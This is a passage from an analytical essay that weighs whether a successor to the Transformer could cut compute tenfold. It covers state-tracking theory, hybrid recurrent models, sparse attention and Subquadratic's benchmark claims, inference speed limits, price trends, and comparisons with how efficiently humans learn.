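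*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) offers a theory that would allow a larger gain. Under this theory, the growth rate of the horizon is proportional to the growth rate of a company's total research compute, because researchers find better methods through experiments, which also need compute. If total compute also grows fivefold a year, each tenfold increase goes with a horizon 5 to 20 times as long. An architecture that let researchers run experiments with a tenth of the compute might bring some of this extra gain, but only after they had run the experiments and learned from them.

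A horizon in hours still covers only software and research tasks, so a tenfold rise is little evidence of improvement in, for instance, legal advice. The tasks also have to get longer as models improve, and a skilled person has to work through each new one to time it. The formula that links Epoch's scale to METR's gives GPT-5, released in August 2025, a horizon of about three hours. At four to seven months per doubling, the best models of October 2026 would have horizons of 12 to 34 hours.

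| Measure | Can a model be "ten times" better? | Added by ten times the compute | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | No | 12 points (GPQA Diamond), 17 (hardest MATH problems) | Scores stop at 100% |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | No, only so many points better | About 8 points (6 to 14) | Arbitrary zero and unit |
| METR time horizon | Yes, in hours | About 2 to 3.4 times | Few kinds of task, and long ones are costly to time |

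The last two estimates in the table assume Ho's very uncertain rate of software progress, and they count effective compute.

If the new architecture needs less compute to run as well as to train, models can also do more work with the same compute. Tadepalli separates capability, the share of AI research tasks that models can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work they do per unit of compute. Suppose language models can do half the tasks and supply as much labour as the human staff. In Tadepalli's model, research output is then twice what the people would produce alone. Making the language models ten times as efficient raises it to 4.3 times. Unlimited compute would raise it to at most 5.9 times, because the research also needs the other half of the tasks, which only people can do.

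### Following the ball

A new architecture might also do something that Transformers can't do at any affordable size. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions the possibility that better algorithms can bring qualitatively new capabilities. The candidate capability with the strongest theoretical support is state tracking, or keeping up with a situation as it changes.

If a ball is under the first of five cups and we swap cups 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 2 again, the ball ends up in third place. If we swap 2 and 3 first, then swap 1 and 2 twice, it ends up in first place. The swaps are the same, so the difference comes only from their order. Tracking the variables in a program that keeps exchanging their values poses the same problem, as does following a list of chess moves.

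A person follows the game one swap at a time. A token in a Transformer can use all earlier tokens at once, but only what the layer below has computed for them. If each layer applied one swap, a model with 32 layers could follow 32 swaps. A cleverer method merges neighbouring swaps into pairs, then merges the pairs, and so on. A thousand swaps take about ten rounds of merging, and a million take twenty. But the number of rounds still grows with the length of the game, while the number of layers is fixed.

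Complexity theory has names for the two situations. Roughly, TC⁰ is the class of problems that a circuit of fixed depth can solve however long the input is, and NC¹ lets the depth grow with the logarithm of the input's length. Theorists have proved that a fixed-depth Transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰ when it has to give its answer in the next token. The game with five cups is as hard as anything in NC¹. If TC⁰ and NC¹ are different classes, which most theorists believe but nobody has proved, no fixed-depth Transformer can play the game at every length. (With three or four cups there are mathematical shortcuts, and the argument fails.)

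The result concerns games of unlimited length, so it doesn't give a number of swaps at which a particular model must fail. Larger models usually have more layers, so more compute does allow models to handle longer games.

The recurrent layer in Olmo Hybrid can make a swap in a single update. The layer multiplies its memory by I − 2βkkᵀ before it writes anything new. If the key k is (1, −1)/√2 and β is close to 1, that expression is approximately a matrix with the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), which exchanges the first two entries in memory, so "ball" moves to the second cup and "empty" to the first. The original Gated DeltaNet has β where this version has 2β, so it can only blend the two entries.

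### Looking things up

Recurrent models have the opposite weakness, because their memory has a fixed size. If a model reads a list of bits before being asked for the 36th, it has to store all of them, since the question could be about any of them, and a long enough list won't fit.

Merrill and colleagues combine the two tasks in one they call state-based recall. A list holds 0, 1, 0, 0. The variable *a* points to the fourth entry and *c* to the second. After several swaps between variables, the model has to give the entry that *a* points to. If the only swap is between *a* and *c*, the answer changes from 0 to 1.

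They prove that a hybrid can solve this problem at any length even if it switches between layer types only once. The recurrent layers can follow the swaps first, and attention then fetches the right entry. Or attention can first fetch the entries for all five variables, and the recurrent layers then shuffle them. A pure recurrent model can't store the list, and a pure Transformer can't follow the swaps if the conjecture about TC⁰ holds. They also prove that hybrids can solve every problem in NC¹, such as evaluating long logical formulas, if the input comes with enough blank tokens, which give the model extra room to compute.

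The proofs show that suitable parameters exist, not that training will find them, so Merrill and colleagues trained small models on these tasks. On swaps, the Transformer's accuracy fell quickly as sequences got longer, while the recurrent model and the hybrid stayed nearly perfect. On lists of 128 bits, the recurrent model got 68% right, where guessing gets 50%. Only the hybrid mastered the combined task, and without the factor of 2 in front of β, its accuracy on the longest sequences dropped to 57%.

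### From formal ability to useful ability

These models were trained on the exact task they were tested on, and ordinary text seldom requires following 128 swaps. Merrill and colleagues argue that the ability might help anyway. They treat text as a mixture of very many small tasks, so a model that can represent more of them learns more from each token. On this view, a more expressive architecture should lower the constants in the scaling law without changing the exponents. Their fits show this pattern, but a smaller constant could have other causes.

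Li and Merrill (2026) looked for more direct evidence in *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* by running Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid on the same books, news, scientific papers, Python code and web pages, and comparing the probabilities they gave the correct tokens. The hybrid did better on most kinds of token. Its advantage was largest on content words such as nouns and verbs, where it gave the correct token a probability about 3.9% higher, compared with 2.4% for function words such as "the" and "of". The advantage almost vanished on long sequences that had already appeared in the text, as one would expect if attention is good at copying.

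In all seven kinds of text, the hybrid gained more on opening brackets, which start something new, than on closing brackets, which only complete what is already there.

Li and Merrill also wrote test passages in which the model had to recall which of two people had a certain role or attribute. The hybrid did better on these. In another set, the model had to close a bracket or tag opened up to 1,024 tokens earlier, and the Transformer predicted the closing token better at every distance. Both sets require the model to use information from much earlier in the text, so distance alone doesn't explain which model does better.

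This fits the theory, but the result is modest. A model that gives content words a 3.9% higher probability is slightly better at what Transformers already do. The link between content words and state tracking is also a hypothesis, since a noun can be easier to predict for many reasons.

Allen-Zhu (2025) is more sceptical about what training delivers. *Physics of Language Models* compares Transformers with three families of purely recurrent models, using 64 models trained from scratch with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters and one or two trillion tokens. Nearly all the recurrent models matched or beat the ordinary Transformer on the average of 13 standard benchmarks. But the two kinds of model differed on a very simple test, in which the prompt gives the birth years of five people, with unrelated Wikipedia text between the statements, and asks for one of the years.

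| Unrelated text | Transformers | Recurrent models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% or more | 99% or more |
| 500 tokens | 99.5 to 100% | 72 to 98% |
| 2,000 tokens | Above 97% (8 billion parameters) | At most 73% |

The recurrent models had ample memory for five birth years but hadn't learned to keep or retrieve them reliably, so this isn't the failure that the theory predicts. Allen-Zhu argues more generally that whether a model can learn a solution matters far more than whether one exists.

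Almost every model failed at a two-step question. The prompt gives the birth years of three people (Ann, Ben and Cara), matches three more people to them by birth year (Dan to Ben, for instance), and asks when Dan was born. Guessing would be right a third of the time. The Transformers with 8 billion parameters were right about 50% of the time, but adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of that lead. All the other models scored within five percentage points of guessing.

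Allen-Zhu also tried hybrids that alternated attention and recurrent layers or ran them side by side, with different shares of attention. None answered the two-step question reliably. This evidence is weaker than the rest of the study because the study reports only the outcome, not the runs. The study's recurrent models also used Gated DeltaNet without the factor of 2, so they couldn't make the swap that Merrill and colleagues' theorem depends on.

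A Transformer with 32 layers can easily represent the two lookups that the two-step question needs, so a more expressive architecture wouldn't obviously help. Allen-Zhu recommends changing the data by including simple reasoning examples in the training text from an early stage. In earlier experiments with small models and synthetic text full of such examples, a Transformer with an added operation that mixes neighbouring tokens soon learned to chain lookups almost perfectly. The recurrent models struggled on the same text, so architecture did affect how easily a model learned the skill.

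### Writing the steps out

The formal limit on Transformers applies to a model that has to answer at once. A reasoning model can write down where the ball is after each swap, read that note and apply the next swap. Each line needs only one small step, and the number of steps can grow with the length of the game. The two-step question about birth years also becomes two simple lookups. Allen-Zhu cites earlier work in which models could recall facts from training but failed at simple comparisons between those facts unless they wrote them down first.

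Writing out each step takes time and can introduce mistakes. A model that gets each swap right 99.9% of the time has only a 37% chance of following a thousand swaps without a mistake. If it can run code, it can write a short program that makes the swaps exactly. A Transformer with tools therefore already has most of the ability that a new architecture would add for tracking cups, variables and chess moves. The new architecture would remove the need to write out the steps or a program.

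A program is less help with a long novel or a legal dispute, where relationships, promises and secrets keep changing and nobody has listed the changes. A model that kept track of them as it read might do something that current models do badly. Li and Merrill suggest building tests in which new people and objects keep appearing and their relations change. If hybrids did much better on such tests than Transformers that can write out their reasoning, that would be much better evidence of a new ability than the five-cup theorem.

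## How much faster a new architecture could make inference

A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, so inference speed determines how long people wait and much of the cost of each answer. A new architecture could help most with long texts. Hybrids need only about a quarter of the memory for a long text, and sparse attention can make one part of a model fifty times faster, but the whole model usually runs only 1.5 to 6 times faster. Faster chips and lower prices have already brought tenfold gains to ordinary Transformers.

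### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

Inference has two phases. In the first, called prefill, the chip processes all the prompt's tokens at once, and its arithmetic speed limits how fast this goes. In the second, called decoding, the model writes its answer one token at a time. For each new token, the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory, and it does very little arithmetic with each one. Decoding speed is therefore usually limited by memory bandwidth, the amount of data the memory delivers per second.

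A user therefore waits for the first token and then for each token after it. The company running the model also cares about throughput. Its chips can decode for a batch of users at once, fetching the parameters only once to compute everyone's next token. A larger batch produces more tokens in total, but each user gets theirs more slowly.

In February 2026, Anthropic began selling a version of Claude Opus 4.6 that ran 2.5 times as fast. According to Willison, prompts of more than 200,000 tokens cost $60 per million input tokens and $225 per million output tokens, six times the normal price. Smaller batches would explain why the model was both faster and more expensive, though Anthropic may have used other methods too.

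### The speed limit for one user

When a chip decodes for a single user, one division gives the highest possible speed:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / bytes read per token.

A chip that moves 8 terabytes a second and has to read 40 gigabytes for each token can produce at most 8,000/40 = 200 tokens a second. The bytes come from two places:

bytes per token = active parameters × bytes per parameter + KV cache read.

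The 40 gigabytes could be 40 billion parameters of 8 bits each. Suppose the user has also loaded a text of 100,000 tokens, and the model stores 320 kilobytes for each, as in Dubach's estimate for a large Transformer. The cache then adds 32 gigabytes, and the limit drops from 200 tokens a second to 111. Here is what different changes would do to that figure:

| Change | New limit | Is it architectural? |
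|---|---|---|
| Half as many active parameters | 154 | Yes, for example through a sparser mixture of experts |
| 4 bits per parameter instead of 8 | 154 | No, it changes the number format |
| A KV cache a quarter of the size | 167 | Yes, unless the saving comes from storing the same data in fewer bits |
| Three tokens per pass | 333 | Only if the model itself generates tokens in parallel |
| Memory twice as fast | 222 | No |

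Real systems fall well short of the limit. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* calculates the limit for GLM-5, an open mixture-of-experts model, on a server with eight of NVIDIA's B200 chips. Together the chips can read 64 terabytes a second from memory, and with 4-bit parameters the model requires reading about 21 gigabytes per token, so the limit is 3,047 tokens a second. In practice, GPUs "come nowhere close" to that speed.

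A model generating 3,047 tokens a second spends about a third of a millisecond on each token. With 80 layers, it would have about four microseconds for each layer, and much of that time goes to starting and synchronising the small programs that run on the chip. SemiAnalysis adds that each generation of GPUs has two to three times the memory bandwidth of the one before, but the delay before data starts to arrive hasn't improved at the same rate. An architecture with fewer layers would reduce these fixed delays, while one that runs its layers several times would increase them.

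### A smaller cache

Replacing attention with a recurrent layer shrinks the cache enormously, at least in that layer. Merrill and colleagues list the memory that one layer needs for one user, with 16-bit numbers:

| Type of layer | Text it can draw on | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 32,000 tokens | 512 MiB |
| Grouped-query attention, where four queries share each key and value | 32,000 tokens | 128 MiB |
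| Grouped-query attention with a sliding window | Last 4,096 tokens | 16 MiB |
| Recurrent layer from Olmo Hybrid | Any length, in compressed form | 1.05 MiB |

The recurrent layer needs 485 times less memory than full attention, and the gap widens as the text gets longer. But Olmo Hybrid keeps full attention in one layer out of four. Four full-attention layers take 2,048 MiB (a MiB is about a million bytes), while three recurrent layers and one full-attention layer take 515 MiB. The whole model therefore needs just under four times less memory, and improving the recurrent layers could not raise that saving above fourfold.

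The saving is even smaller compared with a Transformer that already uses less memory. If every layer uses grouped-query attention and three out of four also use sliding windows, four layers take 176 MiB. Replacing the three sliding-window layers with recurrent ones reduces that to 131 MiB, a saving of about a quarter.

Olmo Hybrid handled long texts better than Olmo 3 despite its smaller cache. On RULER, a set of tests that require a model to find and combine facts in a long text, the hybrid scored 76.9 at 64,000 tokens and Olmo 3 scored 70.9 when the same method was used to extend both models' contexts. A newer extension method raised the hybrid's score to 85.0. At 4,000 tokens, Olmo 3 scored slightly higher than the hybrid.

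A smaller cache raises total throughput more than it raises the speed for a single user. If the chip from the earlier example has 192 gigabytes of memory, the parameters take 40, which leaves room for four users with caches of 32 gigabytes each. The chip reads 168 gigabytes in every pass, so it makes about 48 passes a second and produces about 190 tokens a second for the four users together. If each cache shrinks to 8 gigabytes, 19 users fit. The chip then reads all 192 gigabytes in each pass and produces about 790 tokens a second in total. Throughput rises fourfold, while the limit for someone using the chip alone rises only from 111 to 167 tokens a second.

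NVIDIA reported that its commercial hybrid Nemotron Nano 2, with 9 billion parameters, generated up to 6.3 times as many tokens a second as Qwen3-8B in tests with long answers. Qwen3-8B is a Transformer of similar size and accuracy, but the two models differ in training and shape as well as in their use of attention.

The Chinese company MiniMax built its M1 model as a hybrid but returned to full attention in every layer for M2. *SubQ-1.1-Small Technical Report*, by Ramirez, Whedon and colleagues, gives the company's reasons. Its experimental hybrids matched full attention on standard benchmarks but did worse on questions that need several linked steps, especially at larger scale. The software for running hybrids efficiently was also less mature.

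### Attending to fewer tokens

Sparse attention keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens but uses only some of them. The simplest version, a sliding window, selects tokens by position, so a layer that uses it can't reach a definition on page 2 from page 300. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open models, selects tokens by content instead.

In DeepSeek's version, a small scoring network called the indexer first compares the current token with every earlier one, using much less arithmetic per comparison than the main attention. The model keeps the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores, and the main attention computes its weights and averages over only those. With a million tokens of context, the main attention skips more than 99% of them. This kind of sparse attention reduces computation but doesn't shrink the cache, because the model still has to store all the keys and values in case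 a later token needs them.

The indexer makes as many comparisons as full attention would, so the computation still grows with the square of the context length. Ramirez and colleagues, who work for a competitor, calculate that the indexer in DeepSeek's V3.2 model requires more arithmetic than the main attention beyond about 52,000 tokens, and 16 times as much at a million.

Even with the indexer, DeepSeek's attention takes far less arithmetic than full attention, because the main attention makes so few comparisons. At a million tokens, full attention would compare each token with about 500,000 others on average, around 250 times as many as the 2,048 that DeepSeek keeps. If a comparison takes the same amount of arithmetic in both cases, DeepSeek's main attention and indexer together take about a fifteenth of the arithmetic of full attention. Verdict reports that the change let DeepSeek roughly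 halve its prices and that, according to DeepSeek, little quality was lost.

### Subquadratic's claims

In May 2026 Subquadratic announced a form of sparse attention that avoids the quadratic cost in the selection step as well. Its post *How SSA Makes Long Context Practical* (2026) reports that this method processes input 7.2 times as fast as full attention at 128,000 tokens and 52.2 times as fast at a million. Another table in the post lists 6.88 and 56.2. These figures cover only prefill, so they don't measure how fast the model writes.

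The company then brought in Appen, a firm that tests other companies' models. Bruccoleri and Sinanan-Singh (2026), in *Benchmarking Subquadratic’s latest model & SSA Kernel*, had access to the algorithm's code and timed it on a B200. At a million tokens it took 381 milliseconds, while FlashAttention-2, a widely used program that computes full attention exactly, took 21.4 seconds. This confirms the 56-fold speedup and that the algorithm's running time grows in proportion to the length of the input.

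The size of the advantage depends on the baseline, though. By Appen's count, full attention at that length takes 9,095 trillion operations, so FlashAttention-2 was doing about 425 trillion a second. NVIDIA rates the B200 at about 2,250 trillion a second for numbers of this precision, so the baseline ran at less than a fifth of the chip's rated speed. Subquadratic says the next version, FlashAttention-3, was no faster on this hardware. A full-attention program tuned for the B200 that reached 60% of the rated speed would cut the advantage from 56 times to about 18. The sparse program also ran at less than a fifth of the rated speed, so it might improve too.

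The new method doesn't process short texts any faster. Ramirez and colleagues measured a single attention layer on an older chip and found that the two methods take the same time at about 16,000 tokens. They don't disclose how their method selects tokens, so nobody outside the company and its evaluators can check why it works or where it would fail.

Ramirez and colleagues took an open-weight model with a context of 262,000 tokens, replaced its attention, and extended the context in stages to two million. This continued training used roughly a trillion tokens, according to Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ 1.1 Small* (2026). Conversion doesn't undermine the speed measurements, and it could help the method spread, since other developers could convert their existing models. But it doesn't show how good a model would be if it were trained with this kind of attention from the start.

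The evidence on quality is limited. The headline claim of 98% accuracy at 12 million tokens is based on 50 trials in which the model had to find one planted fact, and it succeeded in 49. *Putting SubQ 1.1 Small Preview to the Test* (Sinanan-Singh and Rabbani, 2026) attributes that result to a "nano variant" of the model. In May, Subquadratic also highlighted a score of 86.2% on MRCR, a harder test in which the model has to retrieve several items. By June, its researchers had stopped relying on MRCR because the versions that scored best on it were often worse at analysing contracts and large collections of code.

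Will Depue, a former OpenAI employee, thought that Subquadratic may have built something useful but that the "public evidence does not yet justify the stronger claim" of having solved the quadratic bottleneck. The Next Web quoted him in *A startup says it cracked the maths bottleneck holding back AI* in June, when only a handful of people had access to the model. Subquadratic released a successor, Savant, to the public in December 2026, with a context of 4 million tokens instead of the 12 million announced in May. Co-founder Alex Whedon explained that customers need time to get used to such long inputs, Dotson (2026) reports in *Subquadratic releases Savant AI model to bring low-cost, ultra-long-context reasoning to agents*.

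### What the proofs rule out

Subquadratic's claim doesn't contradict the proof by Duman Keles and colleagues that exact attention takes quadratic time, because its model doesn't compute exact attention. The proof depends on the strong exponential time hypothesis, an unproven conjecture about logic puzzles where the goal is to set n on-off switches so that every condition on a list holds. Roughly, the hypothesis is that no method can solve all such puzzles much faster than by trying all 2ⁿ settings.

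The conjecture is connected to attention by the problem of deciding whether two lists of n vectors contain a pair, one from each list, whose dot product is zero. Checking every pair takes about n² steps, and a much faster method would refute the conjecture. Duman Keles and colleagues showed how to turn the two lists into queries and keys so that the output of attention reveals whether such a pair exists. A much faster way to compute attention would therefore refute the conjecture too. The same argument applies to computing close approximations of attention.

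"Much faster" here means a lower power of n, such as n^1.9. The proof doesn't rule out a program that still takes quadratic time but uses a tenth of the operations, which is the size of gain in Altman's bet. The proof also concerns only the worst possible inputs. Alman and Song showed in 2023 that attention can be approximated very accurately in nearly linear time if the numbers in the queries and keys stay small enough. Text is also unlikely to be a worst case, since trained models give most tokens almost no weight.

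The same conjecture also limits what a faster replacement for attention could do. Alman and Yu proved in 2024 that, if the conjecture holds, no method can always find the most similar pair in a large set of documents in much less than quadratic time, while a Transformer can do it in a single pass. A selector for sparse attention faces a similar limit, because finding the best-matching key for every query is just as hard. If Subquadratic's selection step takes linear time, it must miss the most relevant token in some texts, though these may be so contrived that no user ever encounters one.

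### From one layer to the whole model

Faster attention speeds up only the part of the work that attention does. If that part takes a share p of the total time and becomes s times as fast, the speedup for the whole is

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Suppose attention becomes 52 times as fast and the rest of the model doesn't change. If attention took half of the running time before, the whole model becomes 1.96 times as fast. If it took 95%, the model becomes about 15 times as fast. Even if attention became infinitely fast, the model would be no more than 2 times as fast in the first case and 20 times as fast in the second.

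In a textbook Transformer with vectors of length 8,192, comparing and mixing tokens takes about 95% of the arithmetic at a million tokens and 73% at 128,000. Subquadratic's 7.2-fold speedup of this step at 128,000 tokens would make prefill about 2.7 times as fast overall.

Commercial models seem to have moved away from the textbook design. Epoch AI sent prompts of about 50,000 to 900,000 tokens to several of them, with reasoning switched off, and timed how long the first token took to arrive. It then fitted

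time = α + βx + γx²,

where x is the length of the prompt in millions of tokens. The last term is the quadratic part. From the fitted values one can work out how much of the time it accounts for at a million tokens, and how much faster the first token would arrive without it:

| Model | Time to first token at 1 million tokens | Quadratic share | Speedup without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 14.2 seconds | 56% | 2.3 |
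| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.6 seconds | 46% | 1.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 33.6 seconds | 35% | 1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13.4 seconds | About 0 | About 1 |

For Claude Sonnet 5, the time grew almost linearly. Anthropic hasn't published the model's design, but Epoch AI infers that it relies much less on full attention than the GPT models do. If so, a leading developer has already achieved most of the gain that removing the quadratic term could bring.

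A more efficient attention mechanism may do little to shorten the user's wait. The quadratic coefficient of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol is 59% lower than that of GPT-6 Sol, but its first token arrives only 13% sooner with a prompt of 850,000 tokens, and a second later with one of 50,000. These times include queues and network delays, and OpenAI may have changed its servers as well as the model, so the attention mechanism may not account for all of the difference.

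Subquadratic claims that an attention layer in its Savant model needs 575 times fewer operations at 4 million tokens than one with full attention. Its *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) reports that the first token takes 10.28 seconds at a million tokens and 45 seconds at 4 million, which is nearly the linear growth the company promised. But at a million tokens Savant is only 1.3 times as fast as Claude Sonnet 5 and 2.2 times as fast as GPT-5.6 Sol. The models differ in size and hardware, so these ratios don't isolate the effect of attention, but they give an idea of how much of a 56-fold speedup in one layer might remain when a user is waiting for the first word.

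The advantage would be larger at lengths that few models accept today. If GPT-5.6 Sol could take 4 million tokens and its fitted curve still held, it would take about 213 seconds to produce its first token, nearly five times as long as Savant. Most customers use far shorter prompts. Whedon told Dotson that the companies he works with usually stay between 100,000 and 200,000 tokens, even with models that accept a million. At 150,000 tokens, the quadratic term accounts for only about 9% of GPT-5.6 Sol's time to first token. Whedon would reply that people keep their prompts short because long ones work badly, and that they would use more text if models handled it well. Subquadratic says that its customers' applications improved when they used more text.

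Even with a million-token prompt, a faster prefill shortens only part of the wait. If GPT-5.6 Sol then writes 2,000 tokens at 100 a second, the answer takes another 20 seconds. Removing the quadratic term would cut the total from about 43 seconds to 32, a 1.3-fold speedup. Many long prompts also repeat most of an earlier one, as when a coding agent adds a few lines to its history. The provider can keep the cache from the previous request and process only the new tokens, so a faster prefill would save less time.

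### Several tokens in one pass

A chip that decodes for one user spends most of its time fetching parameters, so getting several tokens out of each fetch makes it faster. Speculative decoding does this without changing the model. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model then checks them all in one pass, the way it processes a prompt. The large model keeps the draft up to the first token it rejects and supplies the next token itself. The rule for rejecting tokens ensures the output has exactly the same probabilities as if the large model had generated it alone.

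If the large model accepts each drafted token with probability a, and the draft has k tokens, an average pass yields

(1 − aᵏ⁺¹) / (1 − a)

tokens. With a = 0.8 and k = 4, that is 3.4 tokens. If drafting a token takes 5% as long as a pass through the large model, the four drafted tokens add 20% to the time, and the overall speedup is 2.8. With a = 0.6 it falls to 1.9. When Leviathan, Kalman and Matias introduced the method at Google in 2022, they measured speedups of two to three times. The gain shrinks with large batches, because the chip then has less spare arithmetic for checking drafts.

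Diffusion language models generate multiple tokens in parallel. A common type starts with a block of blank tokens and predicts all of them at once. It keeps the most probable predictions, leaves the others blank, and runs again with the kept tokens as context. If it fills 256 blanks in 32 passes, it averages eight tokens per pass.

The model chooses the tokens in each pass independently, so they may not fit together. Suppose the text is "She moved to" followed by two blanks, and the model gives "New York" and "San Francisco" equal probability. If it fills both blanks at once, it may write "New Francisco". More passes prevent such mistakes but reduce the gain in speed. The method also takes more arithmetic. To write 256 tokens in 32 passes, the model processes 8,192 positions, while an ordinary model with a cache would process 256. The extra arithmetic hardly matters on a chip with spare computing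 capacity, but it slows down a chip that is already fully occupied by a large batch. A diffusion model can therefore have much lower latency than a Transformer that writes from left to right, but also lower throughput.

In 2025 Google announced Gemini Diffusion, which reached 1,479 tokens a second, and compared it with Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small conventional model. Gemini Diffusion scored slightly better on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems (30.9% against 28.5%), but much worse on the science questions in GPQA Diamond (40.4% against 56.5%). Google hasn't published the size of either model, so it isn't clear whether diffusion caused the lower score. On this evidence, Gemini Diffusion offers a large gain in speed for code, but the gain comes with much lower accuracy on questions that depend on knowledge and reasoning.

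### Faster chips and cheaper tokens

Specialised chips have already cut the latency of ordinary Transformers tenfold. The American company Cerebras makes chips the size of a whole silicon wafer, each with 44 gigabytes of memory next to its processors. By the company's specifications, the memory bandwidth is 21,000 terabytes a second, more than 2,600 times that of the chip in the earlier example. In November 2024 Cerebras reported running Llama 3.1 405B, a dense Transformer from Meta, at 969 tokens a second for one user. With 16-bit parameters, generating each token requires reading 810 gigabytes, so a server with eight B200s could reach at most 79 tokens a second without speculative decoding.

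That is a twelvefold difference with no change to the model, although speculative decoding may account for part of it. The speed also requires a lot of hardware, since 810 gigabytes of parameters fill at least 19 wafers. At such bandwidths, delays other than reading from memory become the main limit on speed. NVIDIA describes the same problem in serving a single user at more than 3,000 tokens a second with 100,000 tokens in the cache. Such speeds require very small batches, and the time chips spend coordinating can then exceed the time they save by sharing the work.

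Prices have fallen even faster than speeds have risen. OpenAI charged $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens for GPT-4 when it came out in March 2023. In October 2025 Anthropic charged $1 and $5 for Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model in its range. A year later its successor, Haiku 5.5, cost a tenth as much, at $0.10 and $0.50, according to thezvi in *AI #189*. The newer model is also much better, scoring 89.6% on GPQA Diamond in Subquadratic's comparisons, compared with 67.2% for Haiku 4.5.

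Prices also reflect competition and profit margins, so the cost of running the models may have fallen by more or less than this. Changes to attention may have contributed to the drop, given what Epoch AI found in other Claude models. But smaller models, better training, lower-precision numbers and newer chips all reduce the price of a given level of ability, and none requires a successor to the Transformer. DeepSeek's price cut, by a factor of about two, is the only one that a source ties directly to a new attention mechanism.

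Subquadratic has claimed far more. It says a long-context test that costs about $2,600 on Anthropic's best model cost $8 on SubQ, a ratio of 325, but this compares a small model with a very large one. Subquadratic compared Savant with closer rivals, the Haiku models, and says its costs are similar to theirs and lower only for long contexts.

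## Whether a discovery of that size remains to be made

Nobody has published an architecture that cuts training compute tenfold, so the case for Altman's bet rests on an argument about designs that nobody has built yet. It has four premises:

1. Language models could learn far more efficiently than they do now.
2. A new architecture could deliver much of that improvement.
3. Someone will find it.
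4. Developers will adopt it.

Humans are good evidence that far more efficient learning is possible. It is much less clear that architecture is what limits the models, and a lot of the disagreement among researchers is about this question.

### How little text people need

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. At 16 waking hours a day, that comes to roughly 200 million words by age 18. Developers train the largest models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Ten trillion is about 50,000 times what a person gets, and 100 trillion is about 500,000 times.

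The comparison slightly understates how efficiently the models learn. Their training text covers law, medicine and chemistry in dozens of languages, which nobody could learn from 200 million words, so some of the extra text is needed to cover more subjects and languages.

People also start with what evolution gave them. Patel replies that the human genome is too small to hold a trained network. He puts it at about 3 gigabytes, of which 1 or 2% codes for proteins, while a frontier model's parameters take up terabytes. (At two bits per letter, the genome is under one gigabyte, which strengthens his argument.) He thinks evolution supplied something more like good settings and a good objective for learning. If so, whatever the models lack is small enough to fit in a genome, but evolution took a very long time to find it.

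Children also get information from their senses. Patel estimates that the sights and sounds of a childhood amount to tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, which would shrink the gap to between a hundredfold and ten thousandfold. But people who are born blind or deaf miss much of this information and are no less intelligent. Children can also choose what to look at and ask about. Gwern, in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, accepts that such choices could in theory explain the entire gap but doubts that they do, because what children choose doesn't look like especially good training data.

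Perhaps the brain is simply bigger. It has about 100 trillion synapses, and Patel guesses that frontier models have around 5 trillion parameters. Larger models do need less text to reach a given loss, but the scaling laws limit how much less. In the usual formula, one part of the loss shrinks with parameters and another with text. With the exponents that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022 (0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for text), a model with the best balance has a parameter part 0.82 times as large as its text part. Infinitely many parameters would remove the parameter part completely. The text part could then grow 1.82 times before the loss was back where it started, and that allows

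1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5

times less text. A model trained on ten times more text than the best balance would have more to gain, about 29-fold. Neither figure comes near 50,000. A commenter on *Scaling hypothesis 2 are humans just more over parameterized* makes the same point: more parameters explain about one order of magnitude of a gap of three to six.

Learning to drive is a popular but more doubtful example. A teenager needs about 20 hours of practice, while Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles, according to Transformer. In the discussion of *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, one participant objects that people have had about two decades of "pretraining" before they learn to drive. Patel counts those years and still finds a gap of three or four orders of magnitude.

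Patel's better evidence concerns models that have finished pretraining. They have trained on far more text than any student reads, yet he reports that teaching them each new professional skill takes examples and grading from at least hundreds of human experts. In reinforcement learning, a model may attempt one problem hundreds or thousands of times, while a student does it once or twice. Models can learn a simple task from a few examples in the prompt, but this doesn't change their parameters, so they don't retain the skill after the conversation ends.

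Human learning proves that there is enormous room to save data, but only suggests that there is room to save compute, which is what Altman's bet concerns on the reading that is easiest to test. A model that needed a tenth of the text but ten times the arithmetic per token would need just as much compute. Nobody knows how much compute a brain uses. If each of its 100 trillion synapses counts as one operation a second, a brain performs about 6 × 10²² operations in 18 years, which is less than a hundredth of a training run of 10²⁵ operations. If each synapse counts as a hundred operations a second, the brain's advantage almost disappears.

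### Whether architecture is the obstacle

The Olmo Hybrid results also fit the older findings of Hestness, Bansal and their colleagues that a better architecture hardly changes the scaling exponent. The hybrid reduces the amount of text needed by a factor of about 1.8, far short of 50,000.

The other 2026 results are slightly more encouraging. The growing model and the looped mixture of experts had scaling exponents for compute about 5% higher than their baselines. To see how much more a tenfold gain would take, suppose that a new design ties with the Transformer at 10²⁰ operations and that its exponent is r times the Transformer's. When the new design uses C operations, its gain is

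(C/10²⁰)^(r − 1).

The 2026 designs showed an exponent 5% higher (r = 1.05), which gives a 1.8-fold gain at 10²⁵ operations. A tenfold gain requires an exponent 20% higher (r = 1.2). That is four times the improvement that the 2026 designs showed, but less than the 33% difference between the Transformer and the LSTM in small experiments, so a change of this size would be rare but not unprecedented.

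The obstacle may also be how developers train the models. Gwern proposes using networks with far more parameters than the data seems to justify, and training them with very large steps. Such a network would do badly for most of its training and fail to memorise much, but it might then settle on a solution that generalises as people do. The proposal is speculative, but if it worked, a Transformer might learn from much less text without a new architecture.

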